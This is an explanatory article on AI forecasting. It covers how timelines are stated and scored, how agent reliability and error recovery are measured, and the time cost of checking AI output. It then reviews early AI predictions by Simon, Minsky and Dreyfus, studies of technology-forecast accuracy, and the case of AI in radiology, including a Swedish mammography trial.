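# Forecasts of automated AI research and of reliable AI assistants

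## How AI timelines are stated and what makes an assistant reliable

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers, AI companies and specialist forecasters publish them, and most of the debate is about when AI systems will carry out AI research on their own and when people will be able to use an AI system's answers without checking them. These systems mostly run on large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and produce text or computer code in reply to a request. An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

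### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes a milestone, a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding afterwards whether the milestone arrived. "AI will soon do research" has none of these. A more complete forecast is "there is a 20% chance that by the end of 2028 the leading AI company could dismiss its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress". The test in that forecast comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Cotra (2026) calls the 25% threshold arbitrary in *Six milestones for AI automation*, but the definition is still far more precise than most. No company is going to dismiss its technical staff to test the forecast, so a bet on it would also need an agreed judge.

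Forecasts often come without a rule for deciding whether they were right. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, had to supply his own definition before the prediction could be tested. Under that definition, he gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He also wished Anthropic had predicted intermediate milestones, so that outsiders could judge the forecast sooner.

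The year in a headline forecast can mean several things. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the modal year is the one the forecaster thinks most likely, and the median arrival date is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, and spreads the rest over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. Timelines are usually lopsided like this because a milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now.

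Skewed forecasts also make it risky to estimate the time between two milestones by subtracting one median date from the other. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), Greenblatt's median dates for AI mattering more to AI research than people do and for AI beating the top human experts are about 3.5 years apart. But he expects the wait between them to be about 1.75 years if the earlier milestone comes before 2035.

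A scenario describes one plausible course of events in detail, with dates, and every added detail makes the whole less likely to happen exactly as written. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted this description in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. He said the authors tried to get the most important points right, and he left open whether their dates were medians or modes. A company target, such as OpenAI's 2028 goal for an automated AI researcher, states what the company intends to do. It may reflect what insiders think is feasible, but it does not give a probability.

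Stating forecasts as probabilities makes it possible to score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to a milestone scores 0.09 if it arrives on time and 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question. Exaggeration worsens the expected score, from 0.21 to about 0.27 for a forecaster who believes 70% but announces 95%. One result proves little, since a sound 70% forecast fails three times in ten, so the score becomes informative when averaged over many questions.

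### Three milestones and Cotra's dates

A tool that helps people work, an assistant whose work needs no checking, and a system that does research unaided are different things, though public debate conflates them. A system can be one without being the others. Cotra uses farming as an example of help without independence. If farmers gave up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but if the farmers disappeared, the machines would stand idle and output would fall to nothing. A system can also work independently and still do poor work. Greenblatt set AI agents to work on two software projects of a size that would take people 3 to 30 person-years. In the Redwood Research post, he estimates that they did 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work with little help, but the code was poor. An assistant that looked up bus times without ever making a mistake would need no checking, but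 it would not be doing research.

Cotra builds her milestones on the farming test. Remove every person from a sector and see how far output falls:

- Adequacy is the first point at which the loss is less than total, so that machines make some progress alone, however slowly.
- Parity comes when removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people.
- Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise productivity, as it already would in chess.

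She applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production (the chips, factories, power plants and everything else AI systems need to run), which gives six milestones.

In April 2026 Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, though she would not have been shocked to learn that it had, and she expected it within a couple of years. According to Redwood Research, her median was early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she expected research supremacy within a year of parity. If "a couple of years" means two, the wait from April 2026 is about two years for research adequacy, just under four for research parity and a little over six for production parity. The forecaster, evidence and date are the same for all three, so the wait doubles and then triples only because the definition of "automation"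 changes. Cotra herself warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can "easily double or triple" the median.

The definition can change a forecast even more when the date is far off. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), gave a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. In other cases the definition makes little difference. Greenblatt gave parity in AI research a 30% chance by the end of 2028, and gave a 26% chance to a stricter version in which losing all the people would slow progress by only about 5%.

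Forecasters can agree on a definition and still disagree about timing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could maintain and enlarge its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. Lee expects a weaker milestone, in which an AI system runs a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, at least a decade before robots can do everything those people do. The two forecasts differ because Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon robots will be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and about how much practical knowledge is missing from textbooks.

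### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on a typical try. Reliability is how consistently it does the same task right across repeated tries, rewordings and unusual cases. Two agents with the same average score can differ in reliability. For example, one might solve the same half of a set of tasks every time, while the other has a 50% chance of solving each task on every try. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs in which it succeeds. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. A user can learn to give the first agent only the tasks it does well, but would need to check every answer from the second.

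The Princeton group takes four dimensions of reliability from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails or someone rephrases the request. Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The Brier score applies here too, to the agent's forecasts of its own success. The group defines safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks constraints and how much damage follows. They keep it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that accuracy had risen much faster than reliability. Their tests predate the strongest models of late 2026.

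### Long tasks

Small error rates matter most when steps depend on one another. If each step goes right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing N steps is p^N. A 100-step task therefore succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 90% success |
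|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | under 0.01% | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps | 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with success rate s is roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps, which rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks about ten times as long. Pessimists cite the same arithmetic to argue that errors must accumulate.

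The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that nobody corrects mistakes. Real agents break both assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as they received words, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they could not reason before answering, the accuracy of even the best Qwen and Gemma models they tested fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on later turns dropped further when the experimenters planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Qwen models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

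The 37% figure is too low for an agent that can notice its errors, because it can repair some of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model of a run that is either clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about six in ten survive. The agent then repairs five errors in six before they do lasting harm, which cuts the rate of fatal errors from 3% to about 0.5% per step. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that recovery can greatly improve survival even when the rate of new errors stays the same.

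Whether agents recover from an error depends heavily on whether they receive a signal that they made one. In a survival game described in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit error messages but dropped details and later stages when no message prompted them. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that models correcting themselves without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes get worse. But having evidence of an error is not enough for agents to correct it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. A language model did the classifying, and because the sample includes only failures, it cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover.

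Software with good tests is the favourable case, because a failed test reveals an error with almost no effort. The agent writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats. Greenblatt estimates that on such tasks the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) is about 20 times longer than on METR's more varied set. He also expected a wide gap between success rates by the end of 2026: tasks of years to decades at 50% success, but only hours or days at 90%. In the table above, the ratio is always below seven. Redwood Research attributes the difference mostly to variation between tasks, because a model can fail some tasks while completing others of the same length. A single figure for accuracy per step does not account for this variation.

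### The cost of checking

An assistant that makes mistakes can still save time if its answers are quick to check. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand and the assistant is right 80% of the time. A user who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones from scratch spends, on average, the checking time plus 12 minutes (20% of 60). The total is 22 minutes if checking takes 10 minutes, but 62 if it takes 50, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The break-even point is a 48-minute check.

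Higher accuracy alone saves little time when checking is slow. If each check takes 50 minutes, using an assistant that is right 99% of the time still takes 50.6 minutes on average. The user can save much more time by skipping the check, but whether that is safe depends on how much harm a mistake does as well as how often mistakes happen. With a 10-minute check and 80% accuracy, skipping the check saves time only if an undetected error causes less than 110 minutes of trouble. At 99% accuracy, the limit is 1,060 minutes. A user may therefore need to check every drug dose an assistant suggests but none of its restaurant suggestions.

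OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, *GDPval* (2025), uses the same sum: the model's time, plus an expert's review time, plus the expert's working time multiplied by the share of drafts that fail. The resulting speed-up is 1.12 times with one try and 1.39 times with repeated tries. The announcement's figure of 100 times counted only the model's own time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out that the results depend heavily on the assumption that the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch, when some need only a small fix. It also calculates that even instant and flawless drafts would make the work at most about 3.7 times faster if an expert reviews each one, because the average task takes the expert 404 minutes and reviewing a draft takes 109.

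The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they miss 30% of errors, an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time still leaves 6% of the finished work wrong. Wang and colleagues summarise a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. Another study they summarise compared two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other needed review of 39.2%.

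*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) separates the cost of automating a task from the cost of verifying it. In its model, the cost of verifying rises with the delay before feedback, which ranges from milliseconds to years. Feedback in AI research is often slow. According to Redwood Research, machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive experiments to evaluate a result or considerable judgement to choose and interpret experiments, so little of it resembles the software tasks agents do best, which are cheap to test.

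## Early AI predictions and studies of long-range technology forecasts

Since the 1950s, researchers have predicted when machine intelligence would arrive. The early forecasts usually named an event and a year, but rarely gave a probability or a rule for judging whether the forecast was right. Most of the predicted events did not happen on time, and people who doubt current timelines often cite these failures. Whether the failures should count against a new forecast depends on what the early forecasters said and how they chose their dates.

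### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers, who apply mathematics to management problems. He had written it with Allen Newell, his partner in building some of the first AI programs, and it appeared in print in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts. Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and predicted that within ten years:

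- a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem;
- a computer would write music in which critics found considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like.

Simon and Newell reasoned from the difference between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Well-structured problems, such as scheduling a factory, have a numerical goal and a known method of calculation. Drafting a sick-leave policy is ill structured, because the executive is looking for words and has no formula for a good result. Simon and Newell believed that people solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search, and that computers could do the same. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard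 work on logic. Another program learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, a computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and a manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". The ten-year figure came from an impression of the field's pace, not from a measured rate.

In chess there was no rate to measure. MacHack VI, written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first program to play in a human tournament only in 1967, the year of Simon's deadline. It drew one game and lost four, according to *MacHack Attack*. Its later rating of 1400 was the level of a good high-school player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, Gobet recalls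 Simon pointing out that 30 years instead of 10 was a rather small error. The wait was actually 40 years, so he was out by a factor of four. He was also disappointed that Deep Blue had won mainly by brute-force search, which was not the theory behind his prediction.

The theorem prediction also failed by 1967. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but the date the prediction came true depends on which theorems count as "important". The music prediction had no agreed judges. A generous grader could have counted it as fulfilled almost at once, because a "competent judge" had already told Simon that the Illinois computer's music was interesting. Most theories in psychology did not become programs. The full wording of that prediction also allows qualitative statements about programs, but Conversable Economist's version stops at "or of qualitative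 statements", which almost any theory would satisfy.

In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called his early AI predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

### Forecasts of general machine intelligence

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces the sentence to 1960, which puts the deadline at 1980. Writers usually cite Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation* instead, which would make it 1985. Luke Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the claim, because Simon expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. That context softens the economic forecast more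 than the technical one, because people can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are able to do every job, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. The technical forecast was wrong, since machines in 1980 could not do all the work that people could.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He pointed to machines that played games, learned to play them, and handled non-numerical mathematics and ordinary-language expressions. The mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts and gave ranges for some of them, which was unusual at the time.

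| Forecaster and year | Milestone | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 (range 1972–1989) | 20 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work | 1980 | 20 |
| Good, 1962 | An explosion in science led by machines | 1978 | 16 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved | About 1992–1997, if a generation is 25–30 years | 25–30 |
| Good, 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1994 (range 1984–2004) | 24 |

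None of these milestones arrived on time, although the forecasters were serious researchers in the field. Minsky, John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester wrote the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in one summer. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, argue that this would have looked like the most reliable estimate available. The four proposers had a record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked. Computers could already do calculations that only skilled people had managed, and nobody yet knew that understanding an English sentence would be much harder. By 1982, according to American Heritage, Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems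 science had ever taken on.

### Minsky's disputed quotation of 1970

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not authentic. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", or by 1978 at the latest. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable".

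Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser found two histories of AI that report Minsky's protests, one of which mentions a long written rebuttal, and a 1997 interview in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who helped lead the project to build the robot in the article, said many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. He also said his team never demonstrated the robot for Darrach, although Darrach describes watching it push a block off a platform. The article misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and says the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, whereas one of the histories says it could barely get down a straight corridor.

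Minsky's own account of what he believed in 1970 is weaker evidence. He said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for him endorsing it is from 1981. The rebuttal itself has not been found. Still, three to eight years is hard to reconcile with the "generation" Minsky had given in print in 1967, and its only source is an unreliable article, so the 1967 forecast is the fairer one to judge him by. *Life* also reported that other researchers asked for 15 years, but that remark is no better supported.

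### Dreyfus on early success

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked these forecasts two years before Simon's ten years were up. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) described a recurring pattern in AI research, in which quick success on simple tasks was followed by high hopes and then stalled progress. Machine translation was his clearest case. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about $16 million over the next ten years, but programs still could not choose the right word from its context. Forecasts of a machine that could read printed pages also failed. In 1957 one researcher expected such a machine in about two years, and in 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who collected failed predictions, reported a more cautious estimate of five years.

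Dreyfus complained that AI researchers counted any movement towards the goal as progress. By that standard, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon. The objection is that early gains predict later ones only if the rest of the problem is of the same kind as the part already solved.

Dreyfus used chess to try to show how human thinking differs in kind from what programs do. A chess player first notices something interesting, such as an undefended rook, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then works through the possible moves, which he called "counting out". Programs could count out, but the number of positions multiplies with every move, so they also needed a way to zero in. Dreyfus thought people did this through a vague awareness of the whole board, which a program could not copy by checking pieces one at a time. He made a similar argument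 about language, where the meaning of each word depends on the others. He expected computers to do well at simple formal games and logic, do poorly at chess and go, and fail to understand natural language.

Dreyfus's forecast held up well for the methods of the 1960s. Armstrong and colleagues judge him far more accurate than the Dartmouth group, although he had no background in computing, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right for the right reasons.

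Dreyfus's errors began with chess. In 1967 he played the chess program MacHack and lost. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, says he had believed that no computer could beat even a child. His 1965 paper makes a narrower claim, that no existing program could play even amateur chess, and reports that one had lost to a ten-year-old novice. That too may have been false, since according to the Computer History Museum, a program by MIT students had beaten amateurs by 1962. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section titled "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one titled "Nor Can Dreyfus".

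Dreyfus's larger error was about what digital computers could do. He wrote that major advances in language and complex games would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". Yet Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov largely by searching through possible moves, was a digital computer, and large language models that translate and answer questions about ambiguous text also run on digital computers. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the explicit rules of the time. On that reading, Deep Blue still does not support him, but language models partly do, because they learn from examples instead of following definitions.

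### Armstrong and Sotala's count of AI forecasts

Assessing how forecasters did as a group requires more than famous quotations. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. Two researchers had assembled it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by searching the online literature. Of the predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single median year and compared the years across groups.

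The forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for everyone else, excluding dates after 2100. Over a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing, and the pattern was the same for experts, non-experts and forecasts that had already failed. The central dates of Good's three forecasts also fall within this range, at 20, 16 and 24 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that people predict AI just in time to save themselves from death, a popular explanation for such dates.

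Later checks have cast more doubt on the database than on the conclusion. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a revised version of the database and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also found forecasts missing from the database and discrepancies between original texts and later reports of them. The database is therefore a poor guide to what experts in general believed.

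In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The database appears to have entered the whole survey as one prediction. The 27% were too early, but the largest group put the date after 2022. Nobody asked the respondents how confident they were.

### Which technology forecasts came true

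In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel of technologists and futurists judge whether each item was a good forecast and had arrived in time. Fewer than half met both criteria. Albright also grouped the list into nine fields, including defence, materials, health and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) calls the method reasonable, though the scores depend on the panel's judgement.

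Albright's explanation is that computing followed sustained trends. Chips kept getting better and cheaper, and lower costs let more people experiment, which kept the trend going. The economist John Kay argues that someone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. The predicted undersea colonies and artificial moons were never built. Automated grocery stores became technically possible, but people did not want them, so a forecaster can be right about a capability and still wrong about its use.

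*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared the accuracy of forecasts by method, time horizon and seven other attributes. Only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Expert judgement best predicted whether something would happen, while quantitative methods best predicted when. The forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, so technology forecasters in general do not share the bias that people attribute to AI forecasters.

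### How the grading changes the record

Two essays from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about how accurate futurists are. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a research firm to score old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst, and Karnofsky concluded that the overall record seemed fine. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the programmer Dan Luu scored well-known futurists from a Wikipedia list, including Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku, and found most of them wrong far more often than right. The people who did well in Luu's comparison knew a subject in depth and learned from their mistakes.

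The essays cover different people, which explains some of the gap. The rest comes from choices that any grader has to make. Simon and Newell's four predictions show how much these matter:

| Grading rule | Predictions that pass |
|---|---|
| The event must happen by 1967, on a strict reading | 0 of 4 |
| The event may come late | 2 of 4 (chess and the theorem) |
| The event may come late, and one favourable judge is enough for the music | 3 of 4 |

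Predictions that came true late can reasonably count as correct when the question is whether futurists can foresee developments, but not when someone must decide when to act on a forecast. The difficulty of the predictions also matters, since a score of 50% is impressive if they were surprising and poor if most of them said that existing trends would continue. Karnofsky's "fine" is a judgement about how well anyone could do on hard questions decades ahead, while Luu was looking for methods reliable enough to copy.

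Kurzweil's scores also vary with the grader. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess his predictions and found his accuracy surprisingly good, but well below the score he had given himself. Luu rated him much lower than the volunteers did.

### Have AI forecasts always been too early?

AI forecasts have not always been too early, though people usually argue from this history that they have, and that the latest one must therefore be too early as well. After about 1973, few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and Muehlhauser's sources contain only three individual forecasts of it published between 1971 and 1992. The AI boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high.

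Some early forecasts were cautious, but few people quote them, because they make worse anecdotes than failed predictions of AI within ten years. Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI papers gave no date, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write one down.

The record of past forecasts also has a statistical problem, because any forecast that expires before the event happens must have been too early. Suppose one person a year has said "in 20 years" since 1960, and human-level AI arrives in 2040. By the end of 2026, 47 of the forecasts have expired, all of them too early. The forecasts made from 2021 on will turn out too late, but nobody can know that yet. The record in 2026 would be the same if human-level AI were going to arrive in 2030 or 2100. It does show that these forecasters could not tell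 when AI was coming, which is a reason to give their dates little weight and to use a wider range, with more probability on both early and late dates.

Milestones that have already been reached are a fairer test, and forecasters have predicted them both too early and too late. Simon predicted that chess would take 10 years, and it took 40. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about 50 years a computer would pass for human with at least 30% of questioners after five minutes of conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had passed for human 54% of the time, so Turing's date was probably about two decades too early. The astrophysicist Piet Hut said in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. We can't derive a correction factor for new forecasts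 from three famous cases.

The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new forecast. A reader who used published dates for human-level AI would ignore the forecast, while one who used Kahn and Wiener's full list would give it slightly less than an even chance, or about 80% using only their computing forecasts. A forecast of an automated AI researcher could belong in any of these classes. Armstrong and colleagues observe that people rarely justify such groupings, and they propose asking whether the pattern would have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, passes this test fairly well because it averages the work of many engineers. They are more doubtful of the economist Robin Hanson's prediction of an AI revolution from the timing of earlier leaps such as farming and industry,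 since those leaps could easily have come at other times.

Sorting forecasts by method is more useful than sorting them by subject. Armstrong and colleagues find that experts judge best when they get quick feedback and can break a problem into parts. Neither is possible when guessing the date of human-level AI. Fye and colleagues found that extending a measured trend works better. It still leaves room for intuition, however. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 all extended the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. That growth could be measured, but how much computing power would be enough, and whether computing power alone would be sufficient, remained matters of opinion.

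Armstrong and colleagues distinguish "grind", work that can be finished with enough effort, from "insight", work that needs unexpected ideas. Managers can often predict how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when insight will come. In 2014 they gave the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture then unproved for more than a century, as an example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved.

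## Radiologists and driverless cars

In the 2010s, AI researchers and company leaders confidently predicted when AI would automate two jobs, reading medical scans and driving. Most of those dates have passed. Hospitals employ more radiologists than before, while driverless taxis carry passengers in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the best-known of these forecasts at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. As The New Republic quotes him, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, but added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026. Hinton expected deep learning, which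 trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples, to do better because it would gain far more experience than any doctor.

The economist Joshua Gans was there and recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from images and his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do and how hospitals work, which he knew much less about. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

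Demand for radiologists went up. Gans quotes figures from Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* showing that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Mousa puts average pay that year at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives $571,000. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

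AI quickly matched experts on narrow tasks. In 2017, a year after Hinton spoke, researchers released CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But most of the tools look for one condition in one type of image. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work, and they would return a list of separate answers instead of a description of the scan.

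### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence on what AI adds comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but software selected which ones needed a second reader and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

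Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) also summarises the trial's earlier results, which showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. ecancer reported this as a 12% reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so AI may have made no difference. The result narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, which was the researchers' aim.

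The trial supports Hinton on image reading more than his critics usually admit, since one radiologist with AI could often replace two without it. But the trial did not test AI alone, and using AI this way would save less work in the United States, where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

### Why reading images did not replace the job

Radiologists spend about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest on supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and changing how technicians carry out scans. If AI did all the diagnosis instantly and nobody checked it, each radiologist could handle at most 1.5 times as many patients. Cutting diagnosis time by 44% would free about 15% of the working day. If the number of scans grows faster than radiologists' capacity, hospitals still need more radiologists.

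Radiologists don't leave the diagnosis to AI, because they are responsible for its mistakes. According to a report on MedicalBrief, they are likely to keep double-checking everything, which could cancel out much of the time saved. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the tools to backseat drivers and thinks radiologists could leave the diagnosis only to an extremely reliable one.

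False alarms add to the checking when a disease is uncommon. The Swedish figures imply that about eight women in 1,000 had cancer. Even though the AI correctly clears 98.5% of healthy women, using it to screen 1,000 women would find about six cancers and raise about 15 false alarms, and someone would have to work out which of the flagged women had cancer.

Regulation and insurance slow adoption further. A developer that retrains an approved model needs new approval, and insurers are wary of automated diagnosis because one fault could harm many patients. Some hospital leaders think these barriers are a bigger obstacle than the technology's limits. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's opinion piece disputes this, and hospitals have not tried replacing radiologists on a large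 enough scale to settle the question.

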